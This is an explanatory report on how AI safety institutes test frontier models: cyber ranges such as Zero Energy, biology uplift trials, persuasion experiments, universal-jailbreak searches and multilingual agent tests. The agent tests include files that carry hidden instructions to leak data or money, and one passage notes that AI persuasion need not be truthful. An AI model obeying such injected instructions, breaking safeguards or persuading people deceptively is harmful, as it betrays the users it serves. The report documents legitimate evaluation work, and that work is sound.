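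In a capture-the-flag challenge, the model attacks a single target that it knows contains a weakness. AISI started by adapting public challenges of this kind. In the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that they were not enough for advanced models because they were too simple and unrealistic and hardly represented the monitoring that defenders do. AISI therefore began building its own networks, with several operating systems, realistic layouts and some defensive tools.

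In a range, the agent has to plan an attack across many machines, and each step depends on earlier ones. If an agent has a 95 per cent chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, its chance of completing them all is 0.95 to the power of 32, or about 19 per cent. This is too pessimistic for a real agent, which can retry failed steps. But a short challenge can't show whether the agent will do that, or whether it will remember what it learned a day earlier.

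### Goal, steps, human time and budget

The designers start with a goal an attacker might have. In The Last Ones, AISI's best-known range, the agent must steal sensitive data from a protected database inside a simulated company. McFadyen and colleagues, who reused results from this range, describe a chain of 32 steps grouped into 9 milestones. Because AISI planted the weaknesses, it knows the route in advance and can tell how far an agent got before failing.

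AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours for the whole attack. Testers can get such a figure by timing skilled people, which is expensive for a task of this length, or by asking experts how long each step should take and adding up the answers. The second method probably underestimates the time, because experts who know the route may forget how long a newcomer would spend on dead ends.

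The agent in The Last Ones had a standard scaffold, a machine with common security tools, and up to 100 million tokens per run. It could condense its earlier work to keep going.

Testers can check for success by having the agent submit something it could only have obtained by reaching the goal. Software compares the submission with the right answer, so nobody has to judge whether the attack worked. Testers still have to check the transcripts for cheating.

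### Inspect Cyber

Every range needs machines, a connection to the model, and scripts to start and stop the runs. Testers used to rewrite much of the code for this for each new test. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* (2025) is a free extension to the Inspect testing framework that gives cyber tests a shared format. A tester writes two configuration files, one for the evaluation, such as the agent's instructions, and one for the machines. The same range can then have several variants, such as one with a hint in the prompt and one without.

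AISI used the package for several months before releasing it, for single challenges and for ranges that imitated company networks and critical national infrastructure. A shared format makes it easier for another institute to repeat a test, but that institute would still need the range itself, which AISI has reason to keep private.

Inspect Cyber also encourages authors to verify that a task can be solved. If they planted a route, they can follow it to check that it works. This guards against impossible tasks, one of the faults behind AISI's July 2026 incident. The check is much harder for a range with no planted route, because the builders don't know whether a break-in is possible until somebody succeeds.

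### The Last Ones

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 of the 32 steps on average. In AISI's April 2026 tests, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. In May, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was then at 3 of 10, up from the 2 of 10 AISI first reported. The later Mythos version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system which no earlier model had completed, in 3 of 10 attempts.

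The results are weak evidence that Mythos Preview had become twice as good in a month. The earlier version succeeded in 3 of 10 runs and the later one in 6 of 10. If the two versions were equally good, chance alone would divide the 9 successes at least this unevenly about 37 per cent of the time (Fisher's exact test, p = 0.37). AISI would have needed more than 40 runs of each version for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real increase in the success rate from 30 to 60 per cent.

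Completing the range at all is more informative than the exact completion rate, because no publicly released model had done so before April. But The Last Ones represents a small, weakly defended network. AISI notes that its ranges at the time started with the attacker already inside the network. They also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so an agent didn't need to avoid detection.

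### How AISI built Zero Energy

AISI then built a series of harder ranges and published results from the hardest, Zero Energy, on 1 December 2026. Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI designed it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

The network has three separately administered parts, for office work, systems management, and research. Help Net Security lists protections including single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on individual machines. The main change from earlier ranges is that AISI did not deliberately build in a route to the goal.

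Each model started on a machine connected to the network but had no login credentials. AISI told it the objective but gave no hints. To succeed, it had to submit the password hash (a reusable credential) for an administrator's account in the research network, as cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* explains. AISI blocked internet access and monitored the runs separately to keep the agents within the test.

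AISI can list every step of The Last Ones in advance, but it can't do this for a range without a planted route, because it doesn't know which way an agent will go. Testers can still record which machines an agent has reached, but two agents on different routes are hard to compare until one of them finishes.

### The results and the "five hours"

AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed attacks | Median time | Median cost |
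|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 finished runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. AISI acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. Still, the difference in success between Sol and the Astra models is far clearer than any difference in the results from The Last Ones. Even if AISI had run Sol only three times, three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes would give a p-value of about 0.002.

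Many press reports gave a shorter time. The Jakarta Post reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took "just over five hours" to solve the test. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, while the median was 15.4 hours. The five-hour figure is accurate, but it is the fastest of 12 runs, and the fastest time tends to fall as testers add runs.

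An attacker could start 12 runs at once and stop them all when the first succeeded. The attack would then take a little over five hours, but if every run cost as much per hour as the fastest one, the attacker would pay about $600 instead of $50.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that AISI needed five months to build the range. The coverage also said that the model did in five hours what took people five months, but the build time doesn't show how long a human attacker would take to get through the range.

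GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens. The 50 million token limit from AISI's earlier study of token budgets would therefore have stopped at least half of its runs before they succeeded, and AISI might have reported that the model solved Zero Energy only some of the time.

AISI was also struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses about the systems in front of them, designed experiments to test these, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen such behaviour in its earlier ranges. That may be partly because those ranges gave models less need for it, since a planted weakness is usually of a kind that people already know how to exploit.

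### AISI's caveats

Help Net Security and Thesis9 report the many caveats AISI attached to the result. The table adds the direction in which each caveat probably skews the result.

| Condition of the test | Probable effect |
|---|---|
| AISI tested the models with their cyber safeguards off | Overstates what someone could do with the public product |
| Automated protection ran on the machines, but no security team, human or AI, responded to incidents | Overstates success against a watched network |
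| A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, though without credentials | Overstates the ability to break in from outside |
| AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections that didn't work well inside the simulation | Probably overstates success |
| The machines had only the security updates available before September 2026 | Probably overstates success against a fully updated network |
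| The goal was narrow: one administrator's credential | Leaves open whether a model could keep its access or do damage |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems | Unclear, as there are fewer ways in but also less to search |
| The internet was off | Probably understates what an attacker with online resources could do |
| AISI did not try better scaffolds, larger budgets or human guidance | Understates what a skilled attacker could achieve with the model |

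The router fault is the most awkward of these. The models were supposed to get past the company's outer systems first, but AISI says they began "from a position of assumed compromise", as if an intruder already had a foothold, according to Mathur. Zero Energy therefore tested much the same stage of an attack as The Last Ones, but against a far better-defended network.

AISI describes its findings as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is fair about what the models can do from that starting point in that network, but the findings don't establish a minimum for attacks on real companies. Without the head start, the models might have failed in some runs, and a security team might have stopped others.

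The fault is also relevant to OpenAI's classification of the two Astra models as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's safety framework. One criterion is that a model can devise and carry out a new attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. AISI believes its results support the rating. The results are strong evidence that the models can carry out the later stages of such an attack, but much weaker evidence that they can carry out the first.

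### What the range shows about real networks

The NCSC published its own assessment, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), on the same day. Peter Haigh, its deputy chief technology officer, called the result a significant step up. He also warned against treating it as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

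But Haigh noted that Zero Energy may be more secure than many live networks. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices that the NCSC commonly finds. A model may succeed against a firm that has no security team and hasn't updated its servers for a year, even if it would fail against a closely monitored bank.

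Tests on real systems also suggest that the 12 out of 12 should not be generalised too far. The security company Irregular, an OpenAI contractor, tests models on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate on "Hard" challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite". A carefully arranged network can still contain a mistake in how its parts fit together, whereas a model attacking one very secure product may find no such mistake.

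Over two weeks, AISI's engineers and security staff used several leading models to search for such configuration errors in a staging copy of their own research platform. AISI reports that they found and fixed several real ones. People directed this work, so it doesn't measure what a model could do alone. It does show that models can help find faults in a specialist organisation's network, and that defenders can use this ability too.

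Safeguards and monitoring now keep most people from using the Astra models' full abilities, but they may not do so for long. Haigh cited AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the leading closed ones by four to six months, and expected open models to reach comparable abilities during 2027. That date is an extrapolation, and when AISI measured the lag earlier in 2026, it cautioned that the figure could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps.

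Haigh's advice to organisations was mostly familiar: take systems off the internet if they don't need to be there, fix flaws within hours instead of days, watch continuously for intruders, and practise recovering from an attack. He also told them to treat any risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

### How fast the ability is growing

AISI also measures progress by time horizon, which it calculates from a narrow suite of separate cyber tasks. In November 2025, it estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months, based on growth since late 2024 in the horizon for tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes both figures and reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the trend.

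At the revised doubling time of 4.7 months, the horizon grows almost sixfold in a year, compared with 2.8-fold at the earlier estimate of 8 months. AISI limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens for the February estimate, so the true pace may have been faster. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports AISI's more recent view that the strongest models released since February are improving even faster, but gives no new doubling time.

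Zero Energy is hard to place on this curve. About five months passed between AISI's report that a model had finished The Last Ones and the release of GPT-6 Astra, enough for little more than one doubling at the February rate. Solving Zero Energy would roughly match the trend if the range would take a human expert 40 hours, but would mean much faster progress if it would take 200. AISI considers the new range significantly harder but can't say precisely by how much.

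### Five months to build, solved on first use

Two models released in 2026 solved Zero Energy the first time AISI used it. AISI had predicted that no model released that year would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

Most of the cost of a range comes from building it, before the first run. At the median price, 12 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000 and 11 runs of GPT-6 Astra about $4,700. Even a team of five would put about two years of combined work into a five-month project. An institute with CAISI's budget could easily afford the runs but might struggle to build a new range twice a year.

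Builders also have to design ranges for future models. Suppose a range takes five months to build and should stay unsolved for another five. If the length of tasks that models can complete, measured in human working time, doubles every 4.7 months, the range has to be more than four times as long as the longest tasks they can complete when building begins. Recent models have improved faster than this trend, so even that may not be enough.

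A solved range is still useful. Time and cost distinguish GPT-6 Astra from GPT-6.2 Astra, although the success rate no longer does. AISI plans to run other companies' models on Zero Energy. The range could also show when open-weight models catch up.

Changing an existing range should be cheaper than building a new one. The transcripts show how the agents got in, so the builders can close those routes and see whether the models find others. AISI intends to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test starts from outside and inside the network separately. It could then measure how often a model breaks in as well as what it does afterwards. Adding defenders who respond to alerts would show whether models can succeed against an active defence, which matters most to a company with a security team. However, human defenders would have to be on duty for runs of 15 hours or more,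 and automated defenders would need testing of their own.

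## Human studies, expert grading and tests of safeguards

In a cyber range, the agent carries out the attack itself, so testers can measure the danger without human participants. Making a biological weapon takes laboratory work, which a language model can only advise on. The danger depends on how much that advice improves what a person can do, so testers have to study people as well as the model.

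### How an uplift study works

Researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. One group can use a model, while the other has only ordinary resources, such as internet search. Random assignment should make the groups about equally skilled and motivated, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the model is probably the cause.

The researchers also preregister a primary outcome, the one result by which they will judge the study. If they tested five unrelated outcomes, each with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, they would have a 23 per cent chance of at least one. They also report the size of the effect with an interval around it. Without the interval, readers can't tell whether "no significant difference" means that the model doesn't help or that the study was too small.

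### The laboratory trial of 153 novices

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Massachusetts rather than a national AI safety institute, ran the largest uplift study in a real biology laboratory from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. Its funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by leading AI developers. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it.

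The 153 participants had little or no laboratory experience. Over 39 four-hour sessions, they attempted tasks that stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, but all of them could use the internet, and 77 could also use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, with the safety classifiers switched off. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group each came from.

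The primary outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6 per cent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters, multiplying it by about 2.6, or having any effect in between.

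The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. At the success rate they found, they would have needed about 280 people in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a doubling.

Hong and colleagues also combined the results of all five tasks in the trial, including a warm-up and an extra measurement task. They estimated that models raised the success rate on a typical task of this kind by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86 per cent that models helped at all. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a clear primary outcome would have been. Still, the people with models were ahead at all but one of the steps the researchers tracked. The models of mid-2025 probably helped novices a little and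 are unlikely to have made them several times more successful.

Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. The models also often gave incorrect DNA sequences, which a novice may not recognise as wrong.

The trial shows little about newer models. OpenAI and Anthropic each released a new model during the trial, and Hong and colleagues published the results six months after it ended. They warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate, since both the models and people's skill in using them are improving. The trial also didn't cover obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory or how people with some training would perform. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* recommends repeating such studies regularly, but nobody appears to have published a comparable trial of 2026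 models.

### What AISI has published on chemistry and biology

In a study described in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, novices wrote instructions for recovering a virus. According to the report, those who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds (interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible plan, compared with people who had only the internet.

An odds ratio can sound larger than the change in success rates. If 10 per cent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that 34 per cent of the model group had done so. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would be 82 per cent.

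AISI found a clear effect on writing a plan, while Active Site found no clear effect on carrying one out. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that on computer-based tasks, novices with models outperformed novices with only the internet, and sometimes even experts. But a good written answer doesn't show that a beginner can do the work in a laboratory. Evidence from real laboratories is scarce and, apart from Active Site's trial, comes mainly from small or short studies, such as the pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025).

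AISI reports from its own laboratory studies that novices with access to a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no success rates and no comparison with people who had no model. The link between heavier use and success is weak evidence that the model caused it, because more determined people may both ask the model more questions and work harder. Hong and colleagues looked for the same link in the cell-growing task and found none.

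AISI said it aimed to publish more of this work. No title in its list of posts up to 26 October 2026 mentions a laboratory study with volunteers.

### How experts grade long answers

In a study of written plans, someone has to judge which plans are feasible. A multiple-choice test doesn't require this judgment, but it shows less about what a model can do. For long answers, experts write a rubric listing what a good answer must contain and what earns partial credit.

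AISI scores laboratory instructions from 1 to 10, and a score below 5 means that at least one essential component is missing. For example, instructions for measuring the caffeine in a cup of tea must include samples of known strength for comparison, because the instrument's reading can't be interpreted without them. An answer that omits them can score no more than 4, however well it covers everything else. Without this cap, a long and fluent answer could score well on minor details despite missing an essential component.

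The authors of the rubric should then have two experts independently grade the same answers, and rewrite any criteria that they interpret differently. On a 10-point scale, ordinary kappa is too strict, because it treats grades of 7 and 8 as just as much of a disagreement as 2 and 9. Weighted kappa takes the size of the disagreement into account:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference between the grades) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

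Weighted kappa is 0.8 if the average squared difference between two experts' grades is 1.5 and pairing their grades at random would give 7.5. Testers should also report how often the experts agree on whether an answer is feasible, because grades of 4 and 6 lead to opposite conclusions even though they are as close together as 7 and 9, which lead to the same one.

Two experts can agree on a score and both be wrong, so AISI checked the scores by having some of the model-written instructions tested in a laboratory. These tests are strong evidence that those instructions work, though a beginner may not succeed with instructions that work for a trained scientist.

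Most of the cost is the experts' time. Suppose an institute tests five models on ten tasks and collects ten answers per task from each model, 500 in all. If two experts each spend half an hour on every answer, grading takes 500 hours and costs £30,000 at an assumed £60 an hour. AISI reduces the work by using an LLM judge. If experts checked only a sample of 100 answers, the cost would fall to £6,000.

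Experts also question models directly, which can reveal problems that no fixed set of tasks covers. This takes so much effort that the AI Security Institute usually tests each scenario only once. A single failure is therefore very weak evidence that the model can't help, though a success shows that it can.

### The persuasion experiments

Persuasion studies don't need graders, because participants report their own opinions, and they are safer to run at a large scale. In June 2026, researchers at AISI, Oxford and two other universities published *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI with skilled human persuaders. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 conversations.

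In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, held a text conversation of about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. The software randomly assigned them to an AI persuader, a human persuader, or a chat with an AI about a non-political topic. The effects in the table are relative to the non-political chat.

| Human persuaders | Preparation | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
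|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 of the best from a tournament of 1,154 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | Choice of topics, 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of these debaters, after coaching | Two further four-hour sessions practising with the AI and reviewing their own results | 9.7 | 4.1 |
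| 19 professional canvassers | Topics a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The intervals extend about 1.5 points on either side of each lead, so AI was clearly ahead of every group. The best human persuaders could win up to £1,000, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain AI's lead.

Speed and length seem to explain most of the AI's lead. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per reply and started almost at once, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did, so a model may not need to be truthful to persuade.

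In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence between AI and canvassers is more reliable, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

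When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They could no longer detect an effect from the human persuaders, and they found no detectable effect on a new donation.

The experiments show that AI can persuade paid volunteers in typed conversations, but not how it would do in speech, against someone the listener already trusts, or with people who would rather not talk to it. The software also stopped people from pasting in prepared text, which kept AI-written text out but may have slowed the human persuaders.

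### How testers measure safeguards

Active Site switched off the safety classifiers to see how much the models could help. The help the public can get from a model also depends on how well its safeguards work.

Testers start with a set of harmful requests that the developer's rules forbid and measure the share that the model answers. They should include similar but harmless requests, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

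They then grade the answers, because a model may comply but give useless advice. Suppose a version without safeguards answers all 100 requests, with an average score of 7 out of 10. Under attack, the protected version answers 90 of them, with an average score of 4. The attack recovers only about half of the unprotected version's total score (0.9 × 4 / 7 = 51 per cent), even though it gets 90 per cent of the requests answered.

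The most serious failure is a universal jailbreak, a single attack that works on many different harmful requests. AISI looks for universal jailbreaks that get answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards, and records how long its experts take to find one.

By December 2025, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested. In tests of biological misuse on two leading models released six months apart, the time it needed to find one rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. The UK government described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement.

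The comparison covers only two models and one kind of misuse, and AISI found that progress was uneven. More capable models were not reliably better protected, and simple, widely known attacks still worked on some recent systems. Biological misuse was among the best-defended areas, and the same model could be much easier to attack on other subjects. Open-weight models were especially vulnerable because anyone who has the weights can easily remove the safeguards.

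In 2026, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on all the harmful cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, according to The Decoder. This test and the earlier seven-hour one covered different subjects and probably different models, so the shorter time doesn't show that safeguards had become weaker. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

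OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is much harder to jailbreak than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on internal and external testing. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI has a commercial interest in it.

### Why finding no failure is weak evidence

The bound of 3/n for an event that never happened in n runs also applies to hours of searching. If experts attack a model for 20 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, and are equally likely to find one in any hour, the testers can be 95 per cent confident only that such experts would need more than about 6.7 hours (20/3) on average.

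Real attackers may also have far more time in total than the testers. If finding a jailbreak took 100 hours on average, 100 equally skilled people working separately would find the first one in about an hour, and whoever found it could post it online. Some attackers may know techniques that the testers didn't try. But AISI expects novices to take far longer than its experts, so a safeguard that experts break in seven hours can still stop many people.

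Chance also affects how long successful searches take. On the same assumption, two equally strong safeguards would produce search times at least 42 times apart in about 5 per cent of comparisons. AISI has better evidence than the ratio alone that the later model was stronger, because the earlier one was broken by a publicly known attack and the later one required a new attack. Repeating each search with several independent teams would give a more reliable estimate but take more of the experts' time.

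### Time, cost and ethics

Laboratory trials are the most expensive of these methods. Active Site's participants attended an average of 37 sessions, or about 22,600 hours in total. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $450,000, excluding staff, equipment and materials. The persuasion experiments were cheaper per person, but expert persuaders are costly. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, so the talking time alone for their roughly 2,000 conversations cost around £55,000.

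An attack on safeguards can take an expert a few hours, but a thorough search for weaknesses has no clear stopping point. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed $1.50 an hour, that would cost about $1 million, or a tenth of CAISI's annual budget.

| | Human studies | Expert grading | Attacks on safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
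| Time | Months, including planning and analysis | Days or weeks, once the rubric exists | Hours to weeks |
| Largest cost | Participants, and laboratories where needed | Experts' time | Specialist attackers and computing |
| Main ethical problem | The study may teach dangerous skills or change people's opinions | Answers may contain dangerous information | A successful attack is itself dangerous if it leaks |
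| What makes a result out of date | New models and more experienced users | New models, though the rubric remains useful | Any change to the safeguards, even if the model stays the same |
| Affordable for a small institute? | Small online studies, but not a large laboratory trial | Yes | Known attacks, but not a long search for new ones |

Researchers can reduce the ethical problems but not remove them. Active Site used a virus that does not cause disease and had outside experts assess the risks of publishing. An ethics committee at Oxford and a review board at AISI approved the persuasion experiments. All participants consented, but nobody told them whether they were talking to a person or a machine. AISI withheld most of the transcripts, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

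A small institute would probably get the most from expert grading. It could hire two or three specialists part-time and reuse their rubric on each new model. It could also repeat known attacks whenever a developer updates its safeguards, to catch old weaknesses that have returned. For evidence about laboratory work, it would do better to help fund a large trial than to run its own with 20 people. If only 6 per cent of novices succeed without a model, a control group of ten would most likely contain no successes.

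## Joint tests and published comparisons between institutes

A government that relies on another country's test results needs to know whether its own institute would have found the same thing. The Network's members have run three joint exercises relevant to this question. The members used these exercises mainly to improve their methods, and usually divided the work instead of repeating each other's tests.

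### The exercises of November 2024 and February 2025

The Network held its first exercise in San Francisco in November 2024 and its second in Paris in February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025). UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* concludes from the early exercises that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

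The second exercise tested whether safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry. Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of tests by Singapore's institute on two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. The institute tested them in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts about privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking, but some languages got only part of it. An LLM judge graded the responses, and people who knew each language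 then graded them again.

On average, the human graders accepted 85.1 per cent of one model's responses and 73.7 per cent of the other's. The published results don't show which model had which score. Safeguards were usually a little weaker in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10 to 15 points of the English results. They were weakest against jailbreaks. On privacy, safeguards were weaker in English than in the best of the other languages, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other.

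Some of these differences came from the translations. One English prompt asked the model to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used a neutral word for copying. Another prompt was meant to get the model to breach the copyright in T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Cantonese grader applied Canadian law, under which the poem has been out of copyright since 2016, so the request was no longer harmful.

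A model could also pass because it had misunderstood the prompt. In a French test, one model was told to avoid discussing space travel and then asked to decode a message about the first crewed Moon landing. It decoded the message wrongly, so its answer counted as acceptable. The models often did not reply in the language of the test. One answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English, and one answered more than three-quarters of the Telugu prompts in English.

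South Korea's four human graders often disagreed too, and some changed their verdicts when they saw a response again. But Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses.

### How the LLM judge compared with people

The judge disagreed with the human graders in 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 per cent in Telugu, 10.6 per cent in Mandarin, 8.9 per cent in Farsi, 8.3 per cent in French and 6.7 per cent in Korean. In the other four languages, the rate was 5 per cent or less.

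The rate of agreement depends on which verdict the testers compare. France's institute found that its graders and the judge agreed in 97 per cent of tasks on whether a response was acceptable. On two of the three datasets, they agreed in about 92 per cent of tasks on whether the response was a refusal.

Japan's institute published a full breakdown for 400 Japanese prompts, which shows the direction of the judge's errors.

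| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that people found unacceptable | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, responses that the judge also found unacceptable | 41 | 11 |
| Responses that only the judge found unacceptable | 0 | 0 |
| Share acceptable, according to people | 80% | 93% |
| Share acceptable, according to the judge | 90% | 97% |

The judge missed more than half of the unacceptable responses across the two models. The most common reason for disagreement in the whole exercise was that a response opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information. The judge often accepted these responses.

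The two zeros may make the judge look better than it was, because Japan's graders could see its verdicts while they worked and may have deferred to it when it rejected a response. In the third exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main grading sheets.

### Agents in nine languages

The Network published the results of its third exercise in July 2025, when it met in Vancouver. The same nine members took part, again without the American institute. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the full account.

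Singapore led a strand on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It tested two models as agents, a larger closed one (Model A) and a smaller open-weight one (Model B), on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Hindi was new, and Cantonese and Malay were no longer included. In some tasks, the user asked for something harmful. In others, the user made a harmless request, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to an outsider. A third group had vague or risky requests that a careless agent might mishandle, for example by posting a password. The tools were simulated, so no real data or money was at risk.

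Model A passed about 46 per cent of the tasks on average, ranging from 33 to 57 per cent across languages. Model B passed about 23 per cent, ranging from 14 to 35. These figures don't measure safety alone, because an agent also failed if it refused a harmless request or couldn't work the tools. In English, about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks ended in such technical failures.

Lack of skill could also make an agent look safer. Model B resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, but Canada's institute suspected the model was worse at following them in Farsi. The institute expects models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in it.

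Canada's institute reported a pass rate of 57.1 per cent for Model A, while France's reported 60 per cent from the same English test. Graders could mark a run as impossible to assess, and leaving out eight such runs would be enough to explain the gap (89 passes out of 148 runs instead of 156).

Two LLM judges graded these runs alongside people. One judge's grades differed from the human grades about 23 per cent of the time and the other's about 28 per cent. Disagreement was generally highest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The judges were usually more lenient than the human graders, but both were stricter in Mandarin. Disagreement rates were higher than in February, perhaps because an agent's record has more steps to assess than a single answer, though the models and tasks had also changed.

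### Which choices changed the results

AISI led the cybersecurity strand and ran the tests with the EU AI Office and Australia, using two further models, E and F, and the public benchmarks Cybench and Intercode (79 tasks). All three started with the same settings and CAISI's version of Cybench, then each varied different settings. The strand therefore shows how much certain settings matter, but not whether three institutes would agree if each designed its own test.

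The table combines these findings with those on language and grading.

| Choice | Effect the institutes found | What they standardised or now advise |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | Small changes in wording altered what a prompt asked for, and partly translated tools broke | Agreed rules on which parts of the code to translate, with human review |
| Grading | Graders and judges read borderline cases differently | Written definitions of passing and failing, and two judges instead of one |
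| Temperature | Higher settings reduced Model E's success but hardly affected Model F's | Try several settings on a few tasks for each model |
| Attempts per task | Uncertainty fell over the first five attempts, then levelled off | Ten attempts in the shared baseline |
| Token limit | Doubling it from 2.5 to 5 million added almost no successes | Find the point where extra tokens stop helping, and set the limit beyond it |
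| Tools | Removing one tool cost little success, but could raise token use 120-fold | Give agents everything they need for the tasks |
| Faults in the environment | Signs of a fault appeared in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's | Check that every task can be solved, and consider excluding faulty ones |

The temperature result shows why identical settings do not guarantee a fair comparison. Model F could choose each token only from its 64 most likely candidates, while Model E had no such limit, so the same temperature probably made E's output more random. The detailed results consistently indicate that E declined, but Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing summary and name F instead, and UK AISI repeats this.

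Some of the faults were simple mistakes. One Intercode prompt named a file "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused 4 of 10 attempts to fail. Other tasks required a download that the sandbox blocked. An institute that had corrected these faults would have reported higher scores for the same models.

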